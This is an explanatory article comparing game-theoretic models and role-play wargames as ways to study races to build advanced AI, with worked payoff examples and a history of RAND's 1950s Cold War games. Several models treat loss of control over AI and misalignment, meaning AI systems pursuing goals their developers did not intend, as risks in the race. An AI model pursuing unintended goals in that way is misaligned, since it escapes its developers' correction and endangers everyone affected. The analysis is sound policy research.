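# Role-play wargames and formal models in the study of AI races

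## Two ways to study a race that has not been run

An AI race is a competition between companies or between countries to build advanced artificial intelligence first. People usually place the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. A competitor that pauses to test a system for dangerous behaviour loses time to one that does not, so both may build faster and less carefully than either would like. Analysts study this problem in two main ways. Some write a formal model, a mathematical description of the race that specifies the players, their choices and their payoffs, and solve it to find what the players will do. Others run a political-military game, in which people play governments or other bodies through a crisis and a control team decides the results of their moves.

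Researchers use both methods because no one has seen a race to AGI from start to finish, so they can't count how often the leader cut corners or the rivals struck a deal. Students of nuclear strategy have had the same problem since the 1950s, because no two nuclear-armed powers have fought a nuclear war. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend games for subjects of this kind, where events are rare or evidence is hard to observe. Tecott (2022), in a review of their work, *Article Review 157*, adds that a scholar who can get real-world data should use that instead.

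Unlike a nuclear war, the AI race has begun. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* describe the two countries as already racing, at some danger to everyone else. Some people even think the leader has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra system in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that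 other definitions require.

Even someone who takes Brockman at his word has seen only the start of what follows, and does not yet know whether the leader will keep its lead, how the rival government will respond, or whether the systems will stay under control. A formal model must state which event counts as winning, and a game's written scenario must describe a situation the players can recognise. Because the term AGI is vague, the designer of either must choose a meaning for it, and the result may depend on that choice.

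### Formal models

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A formal model in this tradition consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number assigned to each player for each combination of choices, and it is higher for outcomes that player prefers. To solve the model, the analyst looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own.

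The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor invites two arrested robbers to testify against each other. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The table below replaces the robbers with two AI laboratories, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

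| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The 4 stands for a first-mover advantage, which is what a company or country gains by reaching advanced AI before its rivals. The laboratory left behind gets the 1. If both are careful or both hurry, they arrive together, but their systems are safer if they are careful.

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. A should therefore go fast whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B, so the only equilibrium in the table is for both to go fast. Each then gets 2, although both could have had 3 by being careful, and a laboratory that slows down alone drops from 2 to 1.

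The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form. The four payoffs are the temptation T (defecting alone), the reward R (both cooperating), the punishment P (both defecting) and the "sucker" payoff S (cooperating alone), and the dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S. Only the order matters, so the 4 above could be 400. Game theorists ordinarily assume that every player is rational, knows that the others are rational, knows that they know it, and so on, but this argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs and act on them.

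This result, however, depends entirely on the order of the payoffs. Suppose a laboratory that hurries runs some risk of losing control of its own system, so that winning alone is worth only 2.5 to it. Being careful (3) is now better than going fast (2.5) against a careful rival, but going fast (2) is still better than being careful (1) against a fast one. The altered table has two equilibria, one with both laboratories careful and one with both fast, and which one occurs depends on what each laboratory expects of the other. The analyst has to judge from outside the mathematics which table fits two real laboratories, or Washington and Beijing.

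Researchers who write formal models of AI races add a good deal to this. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for instance, players choose each round between slower, safe development and faster, unsafe development. But simplifications remain, and some of them matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two players to build superintelligence, which stops when one of them succeeds. The paper acknowledges that a real loser might continue anyway, which would change both the players' strategies and the chance of losing control.

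### Political-military games

Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, drew on some thirty years of such exercises at RAND, the American research institute where analysts developed the form in the 1950s. The version he treats as typical has two playing teams, each representing the top decision-makers of a country or organisation, and a control group, all in separate rooms. Each team first reads a scenario, which describes the situation it faces and how it arose, and a fact book on the forces and agencies each side commands. Jones advises setting the scenario between six months and two years ahead, because the problem may not have time to develop in less than six months and the players' knowledge stops being useful beyond two years.

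The team then argues about what to do and writes its move, which consists of orders to the agencies under its command, messages to other parties, and instructions for what to do if a specified event happens. Usually both teams move at the same time. The control group reads both moves and decides what happens as a result, a step called adjudication. It also plays everyone who has no team, including allies and subordinate agencies, and decides conditions such as the weather. The control group then advances the game's calendar and writes a new situation for each team, containing only what that team would plausibly have learned.

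In one turn of a wargame about AI, an American laboratory might have a system that can do most of its research staff's work, while American intelligence puts the best Chinese laboratory half a year behind. The Blue team, playing the White House, orders tighter security at the laboratory, offers Beijing talks on safety testing, and gives instructions to cut off chip exports if the talks fail. In another room, the Red team, playing the Chinese leadership, tells its intelligence services to steal the system and its diplomats to welcome any talks. Control, which referees the game, decides that the spies steal part of the system and moves the calendar forward three months. Blue then reads that the talks are going well and that the laboratory has found signs of a break-in by unknown intruders. Red reads that its engineers have half of what they need. Each team then argues over what to do next.

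Jones expects a game to have three or four such turns. Each takes the teams three to four hours, and the control group then needs about the same time, so a full game lasts several days. Afterwards the participants discuss what they learned and, more importantly, whether any of it would apply outside the game. If the organisers have run several games on the same problem, they can also discard the developments that the experts among them find implausible and count how often the others recurred.

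### From rigid rules to free play

Games differ most in who or what decides the results. In a rigid-rule game, the designer fixes the permitted moves and their effects in advance, as in chess. In a free-form game, the players may attempt any plausible move, and the control team decides what happens. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes two methods in between: a semi-rigid one, in which the rules produce a result that the adjudicator may overrule, and a consensual one, in which players and adjudicators agree on the result.

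Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, criticised free-form games as unscientific because nobody can repeat them, and rigid-rule games because they shut out any interesting alternative the designer had not written in. Both complaints apply to AI. If the rules let a government only "build" or "pause", players cannot nationalise a laboratory or propose joint inspections. A game that allows any move needs somebody to decide on the spot what a joint inspection would find. Sabin (2021) argues in *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us* that rules work best where physics sets the only real limits. His example is the Royal Navy's wartime study of convoy battles, whose designers knew the ships' speeds and turning circles. Nobody has comparable figures for how soon a government could put a stolen AI system to use.

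A great deal therefore depends on the adjudicator, and experienced people disagree about how to do the job. Jones would keep dice out of free-form games and have the adjudicator choose whichever plausible outcome best serves the purpose of the study. The Ministry of Defence regards chance as a permanent feature of war and wants it in the game. Sabin warns that an umpire who always picks the most likely result produces a history with too few surprises, since over enough events something unlikely is almost bound to happen. An umpire who keeps picking the worst plausible result, which Sabin calls "satanic adjudication", tests the players hard but gives a distorted picture. Tecott notes that adjudicators sometimes push a game where they want it to go without admitting it, and a Lawfare article on method raises the possibility that results may suit the sponsor who paid for them.

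Much of the recent work on AI takes the form of a tabletop exercise, a short political-military game that lasts hours rather than days and is played mostly by discussion. Often a single facilitator runs the game, tells the story and adjudicates. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* of the UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub places the tabletop exercise between a guided discussion and a full game against live opponents, though in practice it can become closer to a discussion. Sabin counts an event as a game only if the participants play groups with conflicting aims and then have to deal, in later rounds, with the consequences of what they did. The later rounds matter because, as Jones warns, a team may choose differently when it knows it has only one move. A cabinet in such a game never faces the results of its decision to race or hold back, so its decision is easier than a real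 cabinet's.

### What the analyst puts in and what comes out

Formal modelers assume the players' preferences and derive their choices, whereas game designers set up a situation and observe what players choose. An early experiment shows how much the derived and observed choices can differ. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND mathematicians usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection, which is the game's equilibrium. John Nash, the mathematician for whom the equilibrium is now named, replied that the result did not refute the argument about a single round, because people who meet a hundred times can reward and punish each other and cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. The observation was sound, but it could not by itself show which assumption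 had failed.

A formal model produces a conditional statement about what happens given particular players and preferences. An analyst who doubts one of the payoffs can change it, solve the model again, and find the value at which the answer flips, as it did above when the prize for hurrying fell from 4 to 2.5. A game produces a record of moves and the arguments behind them, including moves that nobody had thought to list. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued the exercise for educating players, trying out strategies in advance, and identifying problems that need research. These aims are more modest than finding out what would happen. The Ministry of Defence says more bluntly that a game can show that something is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable.

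The contrast between assumed preferences and observed choices is less clear in an actual game, however. If a designer gives the player heading a laboratory a role sheet saying that the first to reach AGI wins, the designer has written a payoff into the game, and a player who then races is partly following instructions. Players' choices also depend on who is invited. Jones thinks a game without knowledgeable players is at best a training exercise, but people who know a subject well arrive with opinions about it.

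### Replicability and external validity

A game is replicable if running it again with other people gives the same result. Formal models meet the equivalent test, since anyone who solves the first table above will find both laboratories going fast. Games are harder to replicate because returning players have learned from the first round and new players bring different ideas. Jones did not think this very serious when the organisers wanted to understand the problem rather than establish how it would end. It becomes serious when someone reports that players "usually" raced or "usually" cooperated. One remedy is to run many games. Another, which both Tecott and Lawfare discuss, is to run them as controlled experiments, changing one feature of the scenario while keeping the rest the same.

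External validity is whether what happens in a game also happens outside it. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that games come closer to real decisions than surveys do, because the players are often officials or experts, and they face live opponents and the consequences of their choices. Tecott accepts much of this but answers that games may be better than surveys and still not good enough, because no player has ever had real cities at stake. She also asks whether behaviour in one scenario would carry over to another. Sabin notes that nobody dies in a game and no company goes under, and he thinks this encourages recklessness in some kinds of game. In an AI game it might as easily encourage generosity, because someone playing a president can give up a technological lead without losing anything real.

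Formal models can also produce results that are perfectly repeatable but wrong about the world, if the payoffs are wrong. Tightening the rules of a wargame makes it more like a formal model, because different groups of players become more likely to act the same way, and their actions depend more on the designer's guesses.

Whether a finding from a wargame deserves more trust than the output of a formal model depends on what people playing governments and laboratories show about the decision to race that formal models leave out, and on how much of that the designers put there through the rules and the choice of players.

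## What formal models of an AI race assume and predict

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It modelled how much safety a team would give up to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later authors treat it as the foundation of the subject. They have changed its assumptions about who is racing, what the racers know and how much a disaster would harm them, and some of these changes reverse its predictions.

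### Trading safety for speed

In this race each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

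A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that preferred a disaster to a rival's success.

The model assigns each team a random capability between zero and some maximum. Complete safety lowers a team's score by at most one point, so when the maximum is large, capability matters much more than skimping on safety. Teams may know everyone's capability (public information), only their own (private information), or not even their own (no information). The paper describes the no-information case as close to the real state of AI research at the time, when groups knew what resources they had but not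 how hard AI would be to build.

The case of two teams with public information takes only a few lines to solve. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, and winning is then worth just under s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

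s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

In the paper's model, the leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning. It therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap and e is the enmity, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. It does slightly better by waiting, which gives it 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Competition in this case makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it. If both teams had taken every precaution, the leader would still have won, with no chance of a disaster, and the payoffs would have been 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

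Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the teams' possible capabilities. The table shows the results of their formulas for a race in which enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

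Extra teams make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. More information can also make it more dangerous, which surprised the authors. A team that does not know how it compares with the others cannot tell whether cutting a corner would change the result, but doing so would certainly make its own AI less safe. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader takes risks if another team is close behind.

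Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to win. Public information can also be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill matters little. The paper suggests building trust between teams and merging them, and in some cases keeping capabilities secret, though it notes that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

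The case for secrecy depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by adding luck. Its model includes "decisiveness", which is how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. When decisiveness is unlimited, the equations give the same result for the leader as the original model, gap divided by enmity, and so provide an independent check on it. When decisiveness is lower, public information becomes safer than private information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain less by cutting corners because luck may decide the race. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

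Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. The example fits, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, so it is weak evidence that the narrower estimates caused the change.

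### When a country gains by accelerating

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, thought the Oxford paper left out why a country would invest in the race at all. In their game, written at RAND, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B, the benefit of adopting AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

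The paper doesn't assign numbers to these variables. If, for example, A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.3 and c is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first.

| | Country 2 at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 at baseline** | 7, 7 | 4.8, 7.2 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7.2, 4.8 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and end with 6 each instead of 7, and with the same even chance of winning that they had at the start. In general, the dilemma arises whenever

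(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The term 0.5 − x is the extra chance of being first that a country gets by accelerating, and A − B is the first-mover advantage. Here the left side is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, which is more than the cost of 1. Since x is above zero, the left side is always less than half of A − B, so a shared cost greater than half the first-mover advantage ends the dilemma, however much accelerating improves a country's chances.

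If c rises to 2, accelerating alone is worth only 6.2, so a country that expects its rival to stay at baseline will do the same. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because accelerating is then worth 5 and staying at baseline 3.8. In this game, a second country that accelerates adds no further danger, so c does not deter it. There are now two equilibria, one in which both countries stay at baseline and one in which both accelerate. A country does better to stay at baseline if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is 60% with these numbers.

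Real governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. With probability p it does not arrive in a given round, and each country collects an interim return, such as the income from existing AI. Call this return C if both stay at baseline, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to keep the same pace throughout, staying at baseline together is an equilibrium when

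((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) × (1 − p)/p < C − F.

Interim returns matter more the longer AGI is likely to take. With c set to 1 again, the interim return per round from the baseline pace has to be only 0.05 higher than from accelerating alone if there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, but 1.8 higher if that chance is 10%.

A country that accelerates alone might well earn more in the meantime, which would make this condition fail. Cooperation can survive even then if the countries can punish each other. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, then both accelerate for good. Suppose C is 1, D is 0.8 and F is 1.3. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, a country expects a total payoff of 11 if it cooperates and 9.84 if it breaks the agreement. If that chance is 90%, it expects 7.11 if it cooperates and 7.22 if it breaks the agreement,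 because AGI will probably arrive before the punishment begins. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, so the paper emphasizes verification.

The game requires some large assumptions:

- The two countries are identical, so neither starts ahead or stands to lose more from a disaster.
- Exactly one country reaches AGI first, and in the single-choice version AGI is certain to arrive.
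- Both countries have the same information and the same view of the dangers. Washington cannot think c is large while Beijing thinks it is small.
- There are no separate companies. Each country sets the pace, and its laboratories follow.

Abraham and colleagues list all of these limitations, along with some less obvious ones. For instance, a country that hurries might have a minor accident and lose its lead when the public turns against AI. The country that finishes second might also gain more by learning from the winner than the winner gained by finishing first.

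### Sabotage and first strikes

In the models described so far, a country can change only its own speed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium both commit sabotage.

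An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each country gets 10 if neither interferes with the other. Sabotage takes 4 from the victim and gives the attacker a net gain of 1, because a better relative position is worth more than the operation costs. A country that attacks alone gets 11 and its victim gets 6. If both attack, each gets 7. Each country does better by attacking, whether its rival is peaceful (11 rather than 10) or hostile (7 rather than 6), so both attack and each gets 7 instead of 10.

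Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, since repetition gave the countries in the Abraham game a way to cooperate. One possible explanation is that threats to retaliate later do little to deter a rival who may soon have a weapon that makes retaliation impossible.

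The same fear can make a first strike attractive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a superintelligence that could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival would have to act before the system was finished, and might judge a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, perhaps only a cyberattack, less dangerous than waiting.

Fear of coming second can also cause a race without any attack. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each side would suffer the catastrophe whichever side caused it, so the catastrophe cancels out when a side compares its options. Similarly, once the rival has accelerated in the Abraham game, a country loses c whatever it does.

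In the last version of Root's game, both countries also face cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and proliferation. Root concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the earlier example with invented numbers, sabotage might also make the victim hurry and hide its work, lowering both countries' payoffs by 2 for each country that sabotages. Sabotaging a peaceful rival would then bring 9, compared with 10 for leaving it alone. Against a hostile rival, sabotage would bring 3, compared with 4 for holding back. Each country would do better by leaving the other alone, whatever the other does. The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out when a country compares its options, because its own behaviour adds to that risk.

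### Changing what the racers know and want

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a war over it or a loss of control would threaten the survival of the country that built it. Each side would therefore rather hold back as long as the other does. They assign each side a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race.

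The paper's payoff table appears to contain a mistake. Read in the usual order, it gives 2 to a country that cooperates while its rival races, and 0 to the rival. Cooperating would then be better whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. Swapping the two numbers gives the game described in the text, which has one equilibrium where both countries cooperate and one where both race. In that game, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This supports the paper's claim that verification can be far from perfect, but the threshold is low only because the paper sets the reward for mutual cooperation at 10.

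*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops the assumption that the two countries are equal. A leader that fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway may then pause, while a country that is behind and less worried races to overtake it, an outcome that a game between identical countries would not produce. The paper also finds that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, because neither side is sure there is anything to win.

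Other papers from 2026 treat companies as the players. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) breaks the pressure to race into parts, including the contest for the prize and the harm that one developer's risks do to others, and estimates each one.

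In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

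If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high levels, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. A leader that is pacing moves a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. Faster safety research helps, but some levels of danger still allow a race even when the research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

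Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, secrecy often makes the race safer. Its teams choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take at the start. Firms that can see each other's progress and react to it can keep each other in check. Real laboratories constantly revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is a better guide to whether they should disclose what their systems can do.

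### The case for simple models

These models are all much simpler than the real race, as their authors know. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements, such as enmity that varies between teams and uncertain information about capabilities, but conclude that the simple version is useful without them. Abraham and colleagues think that a game with few parameters gives policymakers common terms and can help them separate the dangers of the technology itself from those created by countries' incentives, which an agreement might change.

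A reader can change the other assumptions as easily as the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that two accelerating countries cause no more danger than one. Suppose instead that the second country to accelerate adds another 1.5 to the cost for both, and the other numbers in the table above stay the same. Two accelerating countries now get 4.5 each, less than the 4.8 a country gets by staying at baseline while its rival accelerates. If the rival stays at baseline, a country still gets 7.2 by accelerating and 7 by staying at baseline too. The equilibria are now for one country to accelerate while the other stays at baseline, a result Abraham and colleagues consider generally unrealistic for AGI under their own assumptions. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand, which also makes the apparent error in Katzke and Futerman's table easy to find.

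The RAND authors also call their approach "mathematically neutral", which is true of the algebra but not of the assumptions behind it. The assumption about two accelerating countries, for example, determines whether a country should ever hold back while its rival races. The disagreement about racing is over such assumptions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then argues that the payoffs are in the wrong order, because racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than its supporters think.

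They could agree with Abraham and colleagues on all the mathematics and still disagree about whether c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B). Nobody has measured either side of that inequality, and enmity has no unit of measurement, so the 60% chance of disaster in the earlier example is not a forecast.

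## RAND's two Cold War Games, 1954–1956

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND each built a game about the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, and both called it the Cold War Game, abbreviated COW. The Mathematical Analytics Division's version had fixed rules. The Social Science Division thought it absurd and built a free-form game to replace it. Players started nuclear wars in the mathematicians' game, once almost as soon as play began, but never in the social scientists' game.

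*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives. Emery argues that the social scientists' game was realistic enough to make players feel the weight of their decisions, and that this feeling made them more restrained. If he is right, a game can reveal something about dangerous decisions that a formal model leaves out. But the two games also had different rules and players, and those differences may explain the restraint just as well.

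### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer, Alexander Mood and J. O'Connell wanted a way to test Cold War strategies. Helmer pointed out that nobody can experiment by dropping bombs on armies and factories, so an analyst needs a substitute. He reasoned that if the American player followed a prescribed strategy and the other players reacted as the real countries would, the outcome should predict where that strategy would lead.

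A few players jointly ran nineteen countries. Each player represented a centre of power rather than a single country, and could gain control of more countries during play. Every country had a simple economy with five commodities, which it could trade with the others. Players could form alliances, acquire foreign bases, deploy forces, and fight conventional or atomic wars. They could also use underground organisations to sabotage a rival's military effort, start strikes or overthrow governments. A full game took two weeks.

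The designers argued about the equipment with the staff of the Systems Research Laboratory, which hosted the game. The staff complained that boards and chips turned it into "just a game", and feared that players would attend to the chips instead of planning ahead. The two groups settled on pegboards, which stood in the open, so each player could see as much of the others' positions as the room's layout allowed. The staff disliked this too, because the referees could not control what each player learned.

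Helmer thought political experts could help set up the game and supply its figures, but he did not want them to apply their intuition once play began. He compared the human player to an analogue computer whose inputs were stimuli from the game and whose outputs were strategic decisions. The only political scientist among the players objected that the game allowed no real political action. Helmer replied that it had been full of threats, bribes, intrigue and subversion. He also said that he had never aimed for realism, at least in the details.

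### One hydrogen bomb under the rules

The 1955 rules fixed the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack in advance. The table below, which Emery found in the archives, shows what share of its capital, population and forces the target country lost.

| Level | When it applied | Capital lost | Population lost | Forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year, and nobody had hit the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
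| 2 | Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | All cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

In every case, a quarter of the target's "effective population" also went into emergency service the following year. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, players applied only the largest loss. Emery found no further discussion of the table, so it is unclear what made an attack level 3. Level 3 may have been a heavier kind of attack.

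Suppose countries A and B each have 200 units of capital, 100 million people and 50 military units, and nobody has attacked either before. A bombs B in a level 1 attack, so B loses 100 units of capital, 30 million people and 15 military units. If the effective population means the survivors, 17.5 million of the remaining 70 million go into emergency service the next year. That leaves 52.5 million to run what is left of the economy.

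B then strikes back in the same year. Because A has already hit B, the reply counts only as level 2. A loses 60 units of capital, 15 million people and 7.5 military units.

| After both strikes | Capital | Population | Military units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, which struck first** | 140 | 85 million | 42.5 |
| **B, which struck back** | 100 | 70 million | 35 |

Both countries would have done better without a war, but a player who expected an attack would lose less by attacking first. The same pattern appears in the altered table of two AI laboratories. The rules also limited the damage. A second bomb of the same level in the same year did no further harm, and no country could lose more than 60% of its capital or 40% of its people in a year, so a player could keep playing after a nuclear attack.

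Some players used atomic weapons. The minutes of a RAND meeting in May 1954 describe a round in which the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves. A third player, who controlled an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round began in what was then the present, covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

Emery is not certain why. The players may not have taken the game seriously, may have been testing its limits, or may have found losses given as percentages too abstract to disturb them. RAND recorded the whole two-week game, but Emery found no machine there that could play the 1954 recordings. The advantage of striking first is another possible explanation, but the surviving table dates from 1955, so the round described in May 1954 may have used different numbers.

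RAND concluded that the game was educational but produced no definite results about how decision-makers would act. Helmer still hoped that a game of this kind could become the basis of a systematic model of international politics. Mood expected fast computers to allow many more factors without making the game harder to play.

### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, a German exile who headed the Social Science Division, developed the rival game with his colleague Herbert Goldhamer. According to Bessner's *The Night Watchman* (2013), they were reacting against the dominance of game theory and quantitative methods at RAND. *Organizing Complexity* recounts that most of the institute's researchers derided the social sciences as unscientific. Speier considered game theory useful but thought its insights were nonsense when taken alone. He had worked in several American government agencies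 during the Second World War, and Goldhamer had taken part in the Korean armistice talks. Both had seen decisions depend on institutions, culture and chance as well as on calculations of power.

The social scientists also thought that Helmer had hidden judgement in the game's variables instead of removing it. For the hydrogen-bomb table, for example, somebody had to decide that an attack destroys half of a country's capital, and after that no player could question that figure.

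In Goldhamer and Speier's own game, players took the parts of the American, Soviet and Western European governments. The two note that every player had spent time in the country concerned and was familiar with many members of its ruling groups. Most teams had to do what they thought their governments would do. But the American team could follow any strategy it thought best, whatever the current administration's policy, so that the organisers could try out a wide range of them.

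Andrew Marshall and Paul Kecskemeti, two more members of the division, wrote the procedure. A player gave the referee a written, dated move and stated who should know about it. Bessner writes that the player also had to justify the move in writing, using expert knowledge of the country. If the referee judged that a real government could not take such a step, the player had to change the move or skip the turn. The referee could leak all or part of a move to the other side, or give that side false information about it. He could also return the game to an earlier point and have the players try a different move.

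A separate team played "Nature", meaning everything outside governments' control. It introduced famines, popular disturbances, new technology and the deaths of important people. Goldhamer thought that without this team, the game would include only events that governments started. Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who learned the method from RAND, adds in *Political Gaming* (1959) that the Nature team made slow play livelier.

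The players therefore knew much less than those in the mathematicians' game. They could not look across the room at a rival's board, and they had no table of losses. A team that ordered a nuclear attack would have had to wait for the referees to decide what the attack had done.

### Four rounds, 1955–1956

The division played its game four times. The first two rounds were mainly for working out the method.

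| Round | Date | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 1955 | A few days | Eight RAND staff |
| 2 | Early 1955 | A few days | RAND staff |
| 3 | Summer 1955 | Four weeks | A dozen RAND staff, about half-time |
| 4 | April 1956 | One month | RAND staff and three State Department officials, almost full-time |

Real news kept intruding on the early rounds, so the organisers set the later ones slightly in the future.

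In the fourth round, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt of RAND and Jeffrey Kitchen of the State Department played the United States. Edward Page, an American diplomat, played the Soviet Union with two RAND specialists, Raymond Garthoff and Robert Tucker. Three more RAND researchers played Western Europe. Speier and Marshall refereed with Albert Franklin, a dean at the State Department's training institute. Players could also consult economists and physicists, including Herman Kahn, who later became famous for his writing on nuclear war.

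The Soviet team kept modernising its forces but made no dramatic threats and presented its foreign policy as peaceful. This divided NATO. The European governments refused to spend heavily on defence until they were convinced that the weapons and tactics would make sense in the future. As the players realised how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill, the Americans and Europeans began to question the alliance's whole strategy. The French team's unstable governments and shifting commitments frustrated the Americans further. These arguments led the players to work out when the United States might offer to share nuclear weapons with its allies, and when the allies might accept. Goldsen, who wrote an assessment of the round, considered this analysis one of its most useful products.

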